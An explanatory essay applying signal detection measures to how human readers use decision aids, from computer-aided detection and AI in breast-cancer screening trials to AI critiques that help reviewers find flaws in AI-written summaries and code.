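### One lower cut-off for everything

A reviewer could also reach the 76% hit rate without the aid by flagging more readily. But at a d′ of 1.10, that reviewer would wrongly flag about 35% of sound items, compared with 24% for the reviewer who uses the aid well.

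In an experiment described in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, airport screeners inspected images once in their usual way and once under instructions to flag more readily. Their results moved along the same ROC curve. Ordinary d′ fell because the two bell curves in this task have unequal widths, but a version of d′ that allows for this did not change significantly.

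Douer and Meyer call the adjustment after an aid's alarm "compliance" and the adjustment when there is no alarm "reliance". Under the official rules for CAD, marks could add recalls but not cancel them, so the rules permitted compliance but not reliance. In the worked example, a reviewer who follows such a rule would use a cut-off of −0.22 for flagged items and keep the neutral cut-off for the others. The hit rate would be 85% and the pair's d′ would be 1.33, which achieves most of the possible gain, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 29% to 38% instead of falling.

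Even that gain depends on the aid flagging flawed items more often than sound ones. If nearly every mammogram carries a CAD mark, lowering the cut-off for marked mammograms lowers it for nearly all of them. This may partly explain why recalls rose in Fenton's 2007 study while d′ hardly changed. Similarly, if an AI critic always produces an objection, the reviewer learns nothing from the presence of a critique and has to judge its content.

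### When reviewer and aid make the same mistakes

A yes-or-no verdict discards information, because a slightly suspicious item and a glaring one get the same flag. If the aid reported how strong its evidence was, the reviewer could average the two impressions, giving more weight to the better judge. With unrelated mistakes, the best possible result is

d′ of the pair = √(d′ of reviewer² + d′ of aid²)

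The aid in the example has a d′ of 1.05, so full pooling would give a combined d′ of √(1.10² + 1.05²), or about 1.52. For aids that only flag or stay silent, *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a close approximation, which subtracts 0.3 × (d′ of reviewer) × (d′ of aid) under the square root. The result here is 1.40, as in the table.

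The approximation assumes that designers have set the aid's threshold to suit the aid and the reviewer together. They usually set it to suit the aid alone. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that this is generally not the best setting when a person makes the final decision.

Combining a reviewer with an aid helps most when the two are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a reviewer with a d′ of 1 could reach 1.3 with an equally good aid, but only 1.08 with an aid with a d′ of 0.5. With an aid with a d′ of 2, the pair could reach 2.06, so the reviewer would add almost nothing.

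All these figures are upper limits, because they assume unrelated mistakes. A reviewer and an AI critic read the same text, and both may overlook a subtle error in tidy prose. Let r be the correlation between their impressions among items of the same kind, flawed or sound. The standard formula for pooling two correlated measurements is then

d′ of the pair = √[(d′ of reviewer² + d′ of aid² − 2r × d′ of reviewer × d′ of aid) ÷ (1 − r²)]

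In the example, full pooling gives 1.52 when r is 0, 1.24 when r is 0.5, and 1.11 when r is 0.9, which is about what the reviewer would get working alone.

Yes-or-no verdicts lose their value in the same way. If an aid's impression of every item matches the reviewer's exactly and its threshold is at the neutral point, everything it flags is above the reviewer's low cut-off and everything it passes is below the high one. A reviewer who applied the two cut-offs would therefore flag exactly what the aid flagged, and would probably take the constant agreement as confirmation.

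Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, give the example of an aid that is right on 70% of problems and a user who is right on 60%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of problems. If the aid instead solves every problem the user would have solved, that figure is only 70%, and the user adds nothing. Lehner and colleagues therefore doubt the popular idea that aids should imitate human experts.

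### How well people use an aid

People rarely benefit from an aid as much as the model predicts they could. In three experiments with 113 people in total, Bartlett and McCarley showed participants images made of blue and orange dots. In each image, one colour had a 52% chance of filling any given dot, and participants had to say which. Before answering, they saw the answer of an aid with a d′ of 3, which they knew was right 93% of the time.

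With the aid, hit rates rose from about 82% to 90% and false-alarm rates fell from about 14% to 9%. The average gain in d′ was 0.54, but the best use of the aid's verdicts would have added another 0.69. Participants would have gained an extra 0.29 if each had just followed whichever was more accurate, the aid or their own judgment. They moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, to −0.54 and 0.60 instead of the optimal −1.19 and 1.19.

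In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. Participants did no better with this information, although it could have raised d′ further. Awarding points for correct answers didn't clearly help either.

Timid shifts of criterion might explain these results, but people might instead sometimes defer to the aid at random when they disagree with it, however sure they are of their own judgement. Both explanations fitted the data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred timid shifts because the other explanation fitted only if participants had no common tendency, with some almost never deferring and others almost always deferring. Timid shifts are also consistent with people's general tendency to move their criterion too little.

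Douer and Meyer varied how well both the person and the aid could detect defects. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. The overlap between long and short rectangles set the students' d′ at either 1.0 or 2.3, and each student worked with both a weak aid and a strong one.

| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best d′ for the pair | Actual d′ of the pair | Best gap between cut-offs | Actual gap |
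|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The weaker judges gave the strong aid far too little weight. With a d′ of 2.0, they did worse than the aid would have done alone. In the third row, the gap between cut-offs was right on average, but performance still fell short. Those students probably became less accurate at judging the rectangles, so a low d′ for a person and aid together does not always mean that the person misused the aid.

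Later experiments found much the same. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found that their 127 participants fell furthest below the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid could help most. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* extended the finding to a more realistic search. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley reported that changing how the aid's verdicts appeared on screen did not help people make better use of it.

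Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments that people underuse good aids but also give weight to useless ones, including warnings unrelated to what was actually happening. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) found that people doing an air traffic control task detected conflicts between aircraft more accurately when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Those who overruled wrong advice took longer to reach the correct answer than people working without an aid.

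The effect of a prompt also depends on the reviewer's expertise. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared novices with certified screeners. The screeners detected far more accurately, with an average score of 2.31 against the novices' 1.32. An aid significantly improved the novices' detection but not the screeners'. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations would predict this if the aid was closer in ability to the novices.

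### A vote, a place to look and an argument

In most of these experiments, the aid only labeled each item as flawed or sound. Reviewers can weigh that label, but it doesn't help them see anything more in the item, so it doesn't change their own ability to tell flawed items from sound ones. A prompt on a mammogram also shows where to look. An AI critique usually provides a label, a place to look, and an argument that something specific is wrong.

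If reviewers miss flaws because they never inspect the right spot, a prompt that gives a location can improve their own ability to tell flawed work from sound work. Until they look at an error, they have no more evidence of a flaw than they would if the work were sound. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1977 experiment by G. A. Murrell in which people searched for a slightly longer line among 16 lines in four groups. Some cues indicated only that a long line might be present, while others pointed to the group that supposedly contained it. People responded to both kinds of cue but benefited only from the ones that gave a location.

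Evidence from simulated mammograms is harder to interpret. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people's d′ was highest when the software's prompts were correct, lower when it gave no prompts, and lowest when the prompts were wrong. Correct prompts may have helped people see the cancers. But people who merely gave the prompts weight in their decisions, without seeing the cancers any better, would also have a high d′ when the prompts were right and a low d′ when they were wrong. Only d′ calculated across all trials, whether the prompts were right or wrong, would show a net benefit.

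An argument can help more than a vote if the reviewer can check it. Consider a hypothetical critic that names a real flaw in 50% of flawed items and an invented one in 40% of sound items. Used only as a vote, it adds almost nothing. Its d′ is 0.25, and even with the best cut-offs it would raise the d′ of the reviewer in the worked example only from 1.10 to 1.12. Now suppose the reviewer checks each critique, confirms 80% of the real flaws, wrongly accepts 10% of the invented ones, and otherwise keeps a first judgement made at the neutral criterion. If the chances of accepting a critique do not depend on the first judgement, the hit rate rises from 71% to 83% and the false-alarm rate only from 29% to 32%. The overall d′ rises to 1.40. For items with critiques it is 1.92, whereas a vote would have left it at 1.10 both for these items and for those without critiques.

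Lehner and colleagues make a similar point about advice in general. In their example, a user who is right 60% of the time alone gets advice from an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice without being able to tell which half is good. Considering advice takes time, so after rejecting it the user solves only 40% of problems. Together they are right 55% of the time, worse than either alone. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, they are right 66% of the time, still less often than the aid alone. But with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad reaches 68%, which beats both. In this example, the user's ability to recognise bad advice matters more than the aid's accuracy.

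### Why checking may be easier than finding

Checking an error that someone has pointed out is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues point to a similar distinction in computer science, where a proposed solution to certain problems is quick to verify even if nobody knows a quick way to find one.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies the idea to AI explanations. If an AI system says only that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze, but if it also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether the path crosses a wall. Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published experiments and checked whether people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. People with explanations did better in all five tasks where the explanation let them verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three,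 the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, so the split may be less clean than it looks.

Many explanations give reviewers nothing they can verify. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that most influenced its prediction, but the list doesn't show whether the prediction is right. More information can even do harm. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, information added to make the software more transparent lowered people's d′ and made them more willing to report a cancer.

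Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging criticism is easier than producing it. Thirty-two graduates worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly. Others saw two such answers, compared them in a written critique and chose an answer of their own. In a further round, participants saw the two answers and two such critiques. Across these three stages, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% in mathematics and from 72% to 79% to 84% in Chinese reading, where the average time per question fell from 18 minutes to 10.

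However, people in the last round could draw on four other people's work. A fairer comparison is a majority vote among people who answered directly, using the same total effort. That vote was right 82% of the time in mathematics and 80% in Chinese reading. The final round was more accurate on all five sets, but by only 2 to 9 percentage points, so much of the apparent benefit came from pooling several people's answers. The experiment also did not measure how often people accepted a mistaken criticism of correct work.

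Checking a critique is also more useful for showing that work is flawed than for showing that it is sound. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on AI oversight, describes the hypothesis that in many fields it is easier to identify a flaw in a wrong statement than to verify a right one. A reviewer can flag work after confirming one serious error, but refuting a critique rules out only that error, and the work may still contain others.

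## Does more accurate AI make breast-screening readers judge better?

The extra recalls that Fenton found with CAD may have come from poor prompts, or from the way people use prompts of any quality. Modern AI helps to separate these explanations because it is about as accurate as a radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's software with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 British mammograms. The software caught 54.1% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, while the radiologists caught 43.7% with a rate of 4.8%. That is a d′ of 1.68 for the software and 1.51 for the radiologists. (Both hit rates look low partly because follow-up lasted 39 months, so cancers that surfaced long after the screening could count as misses.)

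### The same radiologists with and without AI

In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (Van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021), 18 American radiologists read 240 examinations twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The images came from tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in layers. Sixty-five of the women had cancer, and the researchers favoured subtle cases. When reading with AI, the radiologists could see the software's score for each examination, from 1 to 10, and the suspicious spots it had marked.

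With AI, the radiologists' hit rate rose from 74.6% to 79.2%. The share of cancer-free breasts they correctly cleared was 1.1% higher in relative terms, a difference well within chance, so there is no sign that the extra hits came with more false alarms. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.833 to 0.863. If the evidence curves have equal widths, d′ is √2 × z(area), so it rose from 1.37 to 1.55.

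The software alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.840, or a d′ of 1.41, so radiologists with AI did better than either radiologists or software alone. It is harder to say how much of the available help they used, because that depends on how closely their errors were related to the software's. If the errors were unrelated, ideal pooling would have produced a d′ of 1.97, and the radiologists got less than a third of the possible gain. If their impressions had a correlation of 0.5 with the software's output, the ceiling would be 1.60, and they nearly reached it.

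One experiment does not settle whether AI helps radiologists read tomosynthesis scans better. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement with AI assistance on any measure, for junior or senior radiologists. Some of van Winkel's team worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software the team tested.

Experiments with ordinary mammograms more often give both rates. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 screening radiologists on 150 examinations, half of them showing cancer, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a similar earlier experiment. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Korean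 experiment by Lee and colleagues (2022), who gave 200 mammograms to five breast specialists and five general radiologists.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and Verboom's 12 radiologists, without AI | 81.7% | 11.0% | 2.13 | 0.16 |
| The same 12 with AI | 87.2% | 8.9% | 2.48 | 0.11 |
| Earlier experiment in *ESR Essentials*, without AI | 83% | 23% | 1.69 | −0.11 |
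| The same readers with AI | 86% | 21% | 1.89 | −0.14 |
| Lee's breast specialists, without AI | 74.6% | 33.4% | 1.09 | −0.12 |
| The same specialists with AI | 88.6% | 33.6% | 1.63 | −0.39 |
| Lee's general radiologists, without AI | 52.1% | 29.2% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The same general radiologists with AI | 79.4% | 30.0% | 1.34 | −0.15 |

These results differ from Fenton's. Hit rates rose in all four comparisons and no false-alarm rate rose by as much as one percentage point, so d′ rose each time. In Lee's experiment c fell sharply, mostly because the neutral point moved, since false-alarm rates hardly changed. In the experiment with 12 radiologists, neither rate changed significantly, but the ROC area rose significantly, from 0.93 to 0.97. Weak software therefore seems to explain much of the CAD results.

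Readers still did not make full use of the more accurate software. In Lee's experiment, the AI alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.915, compared with 0.884 for specialists using it and 0.833 for general radiologists using it. Both groups would have done better by adopting its scores outright. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, an experiment in Singapore, the software alone had an area of 0.93, but using it raised the area by only 0.008 for junior trainee radiologists and 0.027 for senior trainees. Neither gain was statistically significant.

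These values of d′ measure the radiologist and the software together, but eye tracking hints at what changed in the radiologists' own reading. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that radiologists with AI looked at the cancer for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but did not find it any sooner. If the marks had mainly pointed out cancers that radiologists would have overlooked, one might expect them to find the cancer sooner. The radiologists also looked directly at less of the breast, 9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%. This is efficient when the marks are right, but it could lead radiologists to miss cancers that the software has missed.

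### Marks after a first reading in real screening

In laboratory readings, cancer is common and mistakes do not affect patients. The closest match to this comparison in a working clinic comes from South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) followed 24,543 women at six university hospitals. A breast specialist recorded a decision, which the computer locked, then saw the AI's marks and recorded a second. The software did not sort the cases or change how many people read them.

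The specialists found 123 cancers before seeing the marks and 140 afterwards. Recalls rose from 1,100 to 1,113, so false alarms fell from 977 to 973. Nobody yet knows how many cancers both readings missed, because the final results depend on a link to the national cancer registry. But d′ rose whatever that number is. If there were 180 cancers in all, the hit rate rose from 68% to 78% and d′ from 2.23 to 2.52. With 160 cancers the gain in d′ would be about 0.4, and with 220 about 0.2.

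As with CAD, some of this gain may come from looking twice, or from a less careful first look by readers who knew help was coming. But it would be unusual for a second look alone to find 17 more cancers with no more false alarms.

General radiologists later read the same mammograms in a simulation. With AI, they found 120 cancers instead of 95 and made 1,690 recalls instead of 1,548. Measured against the 148 cancers that doctors had confirmed by then, their hit rate rose from 64% to 81% and their false-alarm rate from 6.0% to 6.4%. They discriminated better (d′ rose from 1.92 to 2.40) and also flagged a little more readily (c fell from 0.60 to 0.32). The list of confirmed cancers favours the AI, because specialists who had seen its marks decided which women got further tests.

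A Spanish programme also displayed marks without using them to sort cases. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of how programmes use AI, both radiologists could see the marks on every examination. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the programme detected 3.2 more cancers per 1,000 examinations than the control group's 5.8, while recalls rose by 0.7 percentage points from 5.4%. The marks alone are unlikely to explain so large a gain. Unless radiologists without AI were missing more than a third of cancers, the women in the two groups must have differed.

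Germany's PRAIM study is much larger, and it includes a prompt timed like CAD's. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every examination. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. If a radiologist passed an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared and showed where to look.

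The safety net was far more selective than CAD. It would have applied to only 1.5% of examinations, and radiologists had already flagged many of those, so alerts appeared in just 2,233 cases among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, nearly half, whereas Freer and Ulissey's radiologists had dismissed 97.4% of CAD marks. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is fewer than three recalls per cancer, compared with about 19 in Freer and Ulissey's study. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some.

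The comparison between PRAIM's groups needs more caution because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for examinations tagged as normal and read the rest elsewhere. Before adjustment, recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After adjustment for the software's predictions and the pair of readers, recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, and cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect of AI, found almost none, so the adjustment may well be sound. Of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000, about 0.6 was DCIS, an early growth that may never do harm. The researchers had no figures yet for cancers that surfaced after screening, so neither a hit rate nor d′ is available.

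### Sweden's randomised trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, with the software's marks available as support. The researchers measured misses by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not detected them.

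| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 73.8% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| AI-supported screening | 80.5% | 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.66 |

The difference in hit rates was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The programme with AI distinguished women with cancer from women without it better than the standard programme did, and its radiologists did 44% less reading.

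The evidence that AI reduces interval cancers is weaker than some coverage implied. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described a 12% reduction. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and they succeeded.

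Most of the higher hit rate came from cancers found at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 of these per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the known total to 7.95 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.76 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Levman's objection to the CAD studies applies here too. If the control group has just as many cancers and some will only be found at a later screening, its true hit rate was about 63%, and AI raised d′ by about 0.5. If the additional cancers in the AI group would otherwise never have been detected, and are left out, the hit rates are 77% and 74%, and AI raised d′ by only about 0.1. The true gain is probably between these two figures.

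### A better programme without better readers

These results don't show that any Swedish radiologist distinguished cancer from non-cancer better. AI changed how many radiologists read each examination, what they knew about it beforehand, and what marks they saw, all at the same time. No group in the trial had a single radiologist reading without AI, or with the marks but without the scores.

The scores alone could have produced the gain. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian mammograms to test the software version from the Swedish trial. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of interval cancers. In a programme that catches 74% of cancers, about 76% of all cancers would therefore be in the examinations with the top score, which are roughly a tenth of all examinations.

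Suppose a reading team has the control group's d′ of 2.81 and recalls women more readily when the score is 10. It wrongly recalls 8% of the cancer-free women in the top tenth and 0.8% of the others, which averages 1.5%. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to the team's, the team catches 92% of the cancers in the top tenth and 66% of the rest, or 86% overall. That is more than the Swedish trial achieved, even though the team's own discrimination has not changed. The Norwegian figures show that the mistakes do overlap, since the software was much worse at detecting the cancers radiologists had missed. The 86% is therefore too optimistic, but the true figure could be well below it and still exceed the control group's 74%.

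In other trials, the radiologists did not see the AI's output during their normal reading, so it could not have helped them. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, the software acted as a separate reader, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists were blind to its results. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. A British study of 45,602 examinations, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with AI and left disagreements to human arbitrators. The team's hit rate was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and its false-alarm rates were 3.2% and 3.5%. The team's d′ was therefore 1.83 with AI and 1.76 without, and the criterion was almost the same (0.94 and 0.93).

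Sometimes the new procedure deliberately changes the criterion for recall. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior radiologists reviewed women whom the ordinary readers had cleared but the software would have recalled. They were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. Any additional cancers they found could be partly due to the software's choice of cases, the marks it showed them, the extra review or the instructions. An earlier use of AI to select cases for extra review, reported in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, led to 24 more cancers detected and 70 more recalls, and the same explanations are possible there.

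Spain's AITIC trial went furthest in replacing human reading. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, because nobody read those that the software rated low-risk (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, March 2026). According to an abstract reprinted by cancer.fr (2026), cancers detected rose 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose 14.8%, so the trial failed to show that recalls were not appreciably worse.

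The Spanish programme probably became better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without, and the software probably did much of the distinguishing. Recalls and cancers found rose by equal percentages. If the programme had only become readier to recall women, it would have found far fewer extra cancers. For example, a programme that recalls 5% of women and catches 70% of cancers would find only 3% or 4% more cancers by recalling 15% more women on weaker evidence.

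Averaging such trials doesn't isolate AI's effect on the reader's judgment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a 13% higher detection rate with AI (confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher). The review advises against using this figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions. Of the three, only AI-STREAM compared each radiologist's decisions on the same women before and after the radiologist saw the AI's marks.

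### Which radiologists benefit

Some readers can get worse with AI even when the average reader improves. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible disease, and the researchers measured its distance from the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the radiologist who improved most cut their average error by 1.4 points, while the one who worsened most raised it by 1.3. After the researchers allowed for measurement noise, the half who benefited most still improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

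Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI. Neither did their skill without AI, contrary to the common belief that AI helps weaker doctors most. The AI's accuracy on the case at hand mattered more, and inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse.

Yu and colleagues also showed how chance can produce the common belief that weaker radiologists benefit more from AI. A radiologist who does badly by chance on a set of cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without help. When the researchers used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, each additional point of error without AI appeared to add about a third of a point of benefit. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant.

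In van Winkel and colleagues' tomosynthesis experiment, the nine radiologists with the lowest ROC areas without AI gained 0.045 on average, and the nine with the highest gained less than 0.02. Two of the 18 got worse. But this experiment too measured skill and benefit on the same cases, and each radiologist's area had a standard error of about 0.03, so luck could account for much of the pattern. Grouping the radiologists by the share of their working time spent on breast imaging avoids this problem. Specialists gained 0.020 and the others 0.038, with confidence intervals that overlap widely.

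Larger differences in training seem to matter. General radiologists gained more than breast specialists in both Korean studies, and luck in the first reading cannot explain that, because readers were grouped by training. The general radiologists also had more to gain, since the software was clearly better than they were. The trainees in Singapore were in a similar position and gained almost nothing, so having better software was not enough.

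## Do AI critiques help people find real flaws in AI output?

Researchers studying AI critiques have rarely known for certain which work was sound, whereas breast screening researchers can check cancer registries. OpenAI ran the two founding experiments, published in 2022 and 2024. Most of the work that reviewers saw either contained a known error or had never been independently checked, so the experiments measured the detection of real errors much better than they measured false alarms. Both also used AI critics far weaker than current models.

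### Eight critiques beside each summary

Saunders and colleagues asked paid reviewers to write every criticism they could think of about a short summary of one aspect of a longer text. The texts ran to nearly 3,000 words, and reviewers were told to read only as much as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each to be. These reviewers could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

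Each text had three summaries. The model wrote one, a person wrote an honest one, and the same person wrote a misleading one with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers saw each kind of summary with or without critiques, and a different reviewer handled each of the six conditions.

With AI critiques, reviewers criticised 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and most were about omissions, but reviewers also reported a larger number of major and critical errors. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

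Nobody had established which of the model's summaries were sound, so the rise from 54% to 78% could be any mixture of real flaws and false alarms. The lower ratings are just as ambiguous, and they might not help with training, which depends largely on how answers compare with one another. If critiques lowered every rating by 0.7, the order of the answers would stay the same.

Saunders and colleagues raised this problem themselves. Reviewers who see many critiques may sometimes accept a wrong one, and the counts could not show whether a critique was a valid one of a poor summary or a misleading one of a good summary. The team therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check whether reviewers had found the planted flaw and to judge whether each of the other criticisms was valid.

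Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Greater suspicion alone wouldn't explain it either, because distrusting a summary doesn't tell a reviewer which detail is wrong. The check therefore shows that critiques brought real, specific errors to reviewers' attention. But a reviewer who accepted every critique would also get credit whenever one identified the planted flaw, so the check doesn't measure how well reviewers could tell good critiques from bad ones.

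### Why a stable share of valid criticisms is not enough

The writers judged 71% of criticisms valid when reviewers had AI critiques and 73% when they did not. This suggests that reviewers were selective about which AI critiques they adopted. In a separate test, people found the model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones, so adopting them without screening would probably have lowered the share of valid criticisms more.

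However, the number of invalid criticisms rose. Reviewers made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with AI critiques and 0.62 without. Combined with the shares above, this implies about 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with AI critiques and 0.23 without.

Nor can those invalid criticisms be converted into a false-alarm rate. Every summary in this check had a planted flaw and deserved to be flagged, even if some of the reviewer's reasons were wrong. To see how much the lack of sound summaries matters, imagine a study with 100 flawed and 100 sound summaries that produced nearly the same percentages:

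| | Flawed summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | Share of flags that are correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 27 | 10 | 73% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| With critiques | 45 | 18 | 71% | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The share of the hypothetical reviewers' flags that are correct barely changes, but their false-alarm rate nearly doubles. They get slightly better at telling flawed output from sound output, but they catch most of the extra flaws because they flag more readily. The published figures don't rule out that the real reviewers did much better than this.

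Later work on AI reviewers of scientific papers has a similar limit. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged individual criticisms for correctness, importance and supporting evidence. This assesses the criticisms more carefully, but doesn't measure how often reviewers object to sound papers.

In an earlier trial by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers wrote 0.74 criticisms per summary with no AI critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. A longer list probably covers more real flaws, but it also gives the reviewer more chances to accept a bad objection.

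### Reviewing code with a draft already written

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code, using reinforcement learning on people's ratings of critiques. For much of the training and testing, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained bugs that people had already noticed during ordinary rating work, so every program in both test sets was flawed.

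The reviewers were contractors with a self-reported median of five years' Python experience, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers often kept these comments unchanged and often deleted them, but seldom added their own. Other contractors then rated each review without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

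OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, meaning that another contractor preferred the assisted review that often. On bugs that people had already noticed, contractors preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided ones 63% of the time, so by this measure adding a person to CriticGPT did not improve the review. Assisted reviews were more thorough than unaided ones, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained invented problems more often than unaided reviews did, but less often than CriticGPT's.

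McAleese and colleagues thought the most important reason unaided reviewers missed so much was that they wrote shorter reviews, ahead of gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Asking these reviewers to write more comments might therefore have helped them find some of the missed bugs without AI, but the experiment had no comparison group that was asked to do this.

Planted bugs also make it hard to know what the hit rate would be in ordinary work. The bugs McAleese and colleagues inserted were more severe and harder to spot than the ones people had already noticed. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on computer-chip designs, reports the opposite problem, that artificially altered designs concealed the reviewers' tendency to miss bugs. It recommends using real defects where possible.

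### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

Because longer critiques catch more real bugs but also invent more, McAleese and colleagues developed a way to control the balance. For each program, a search procedure repeatedly makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, producing 28 candidate critiques. A reward model scores the candidates, and the procedure chooses the one with the highest value of

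reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger length bonus favours longer critiques. At the four settings tested, CriticGPT's chosen critiques quoted about two, three, four and five passages on average. The bonus therefore works much like a criterion, changing how readily the critic flags problems without changing the underlying model.

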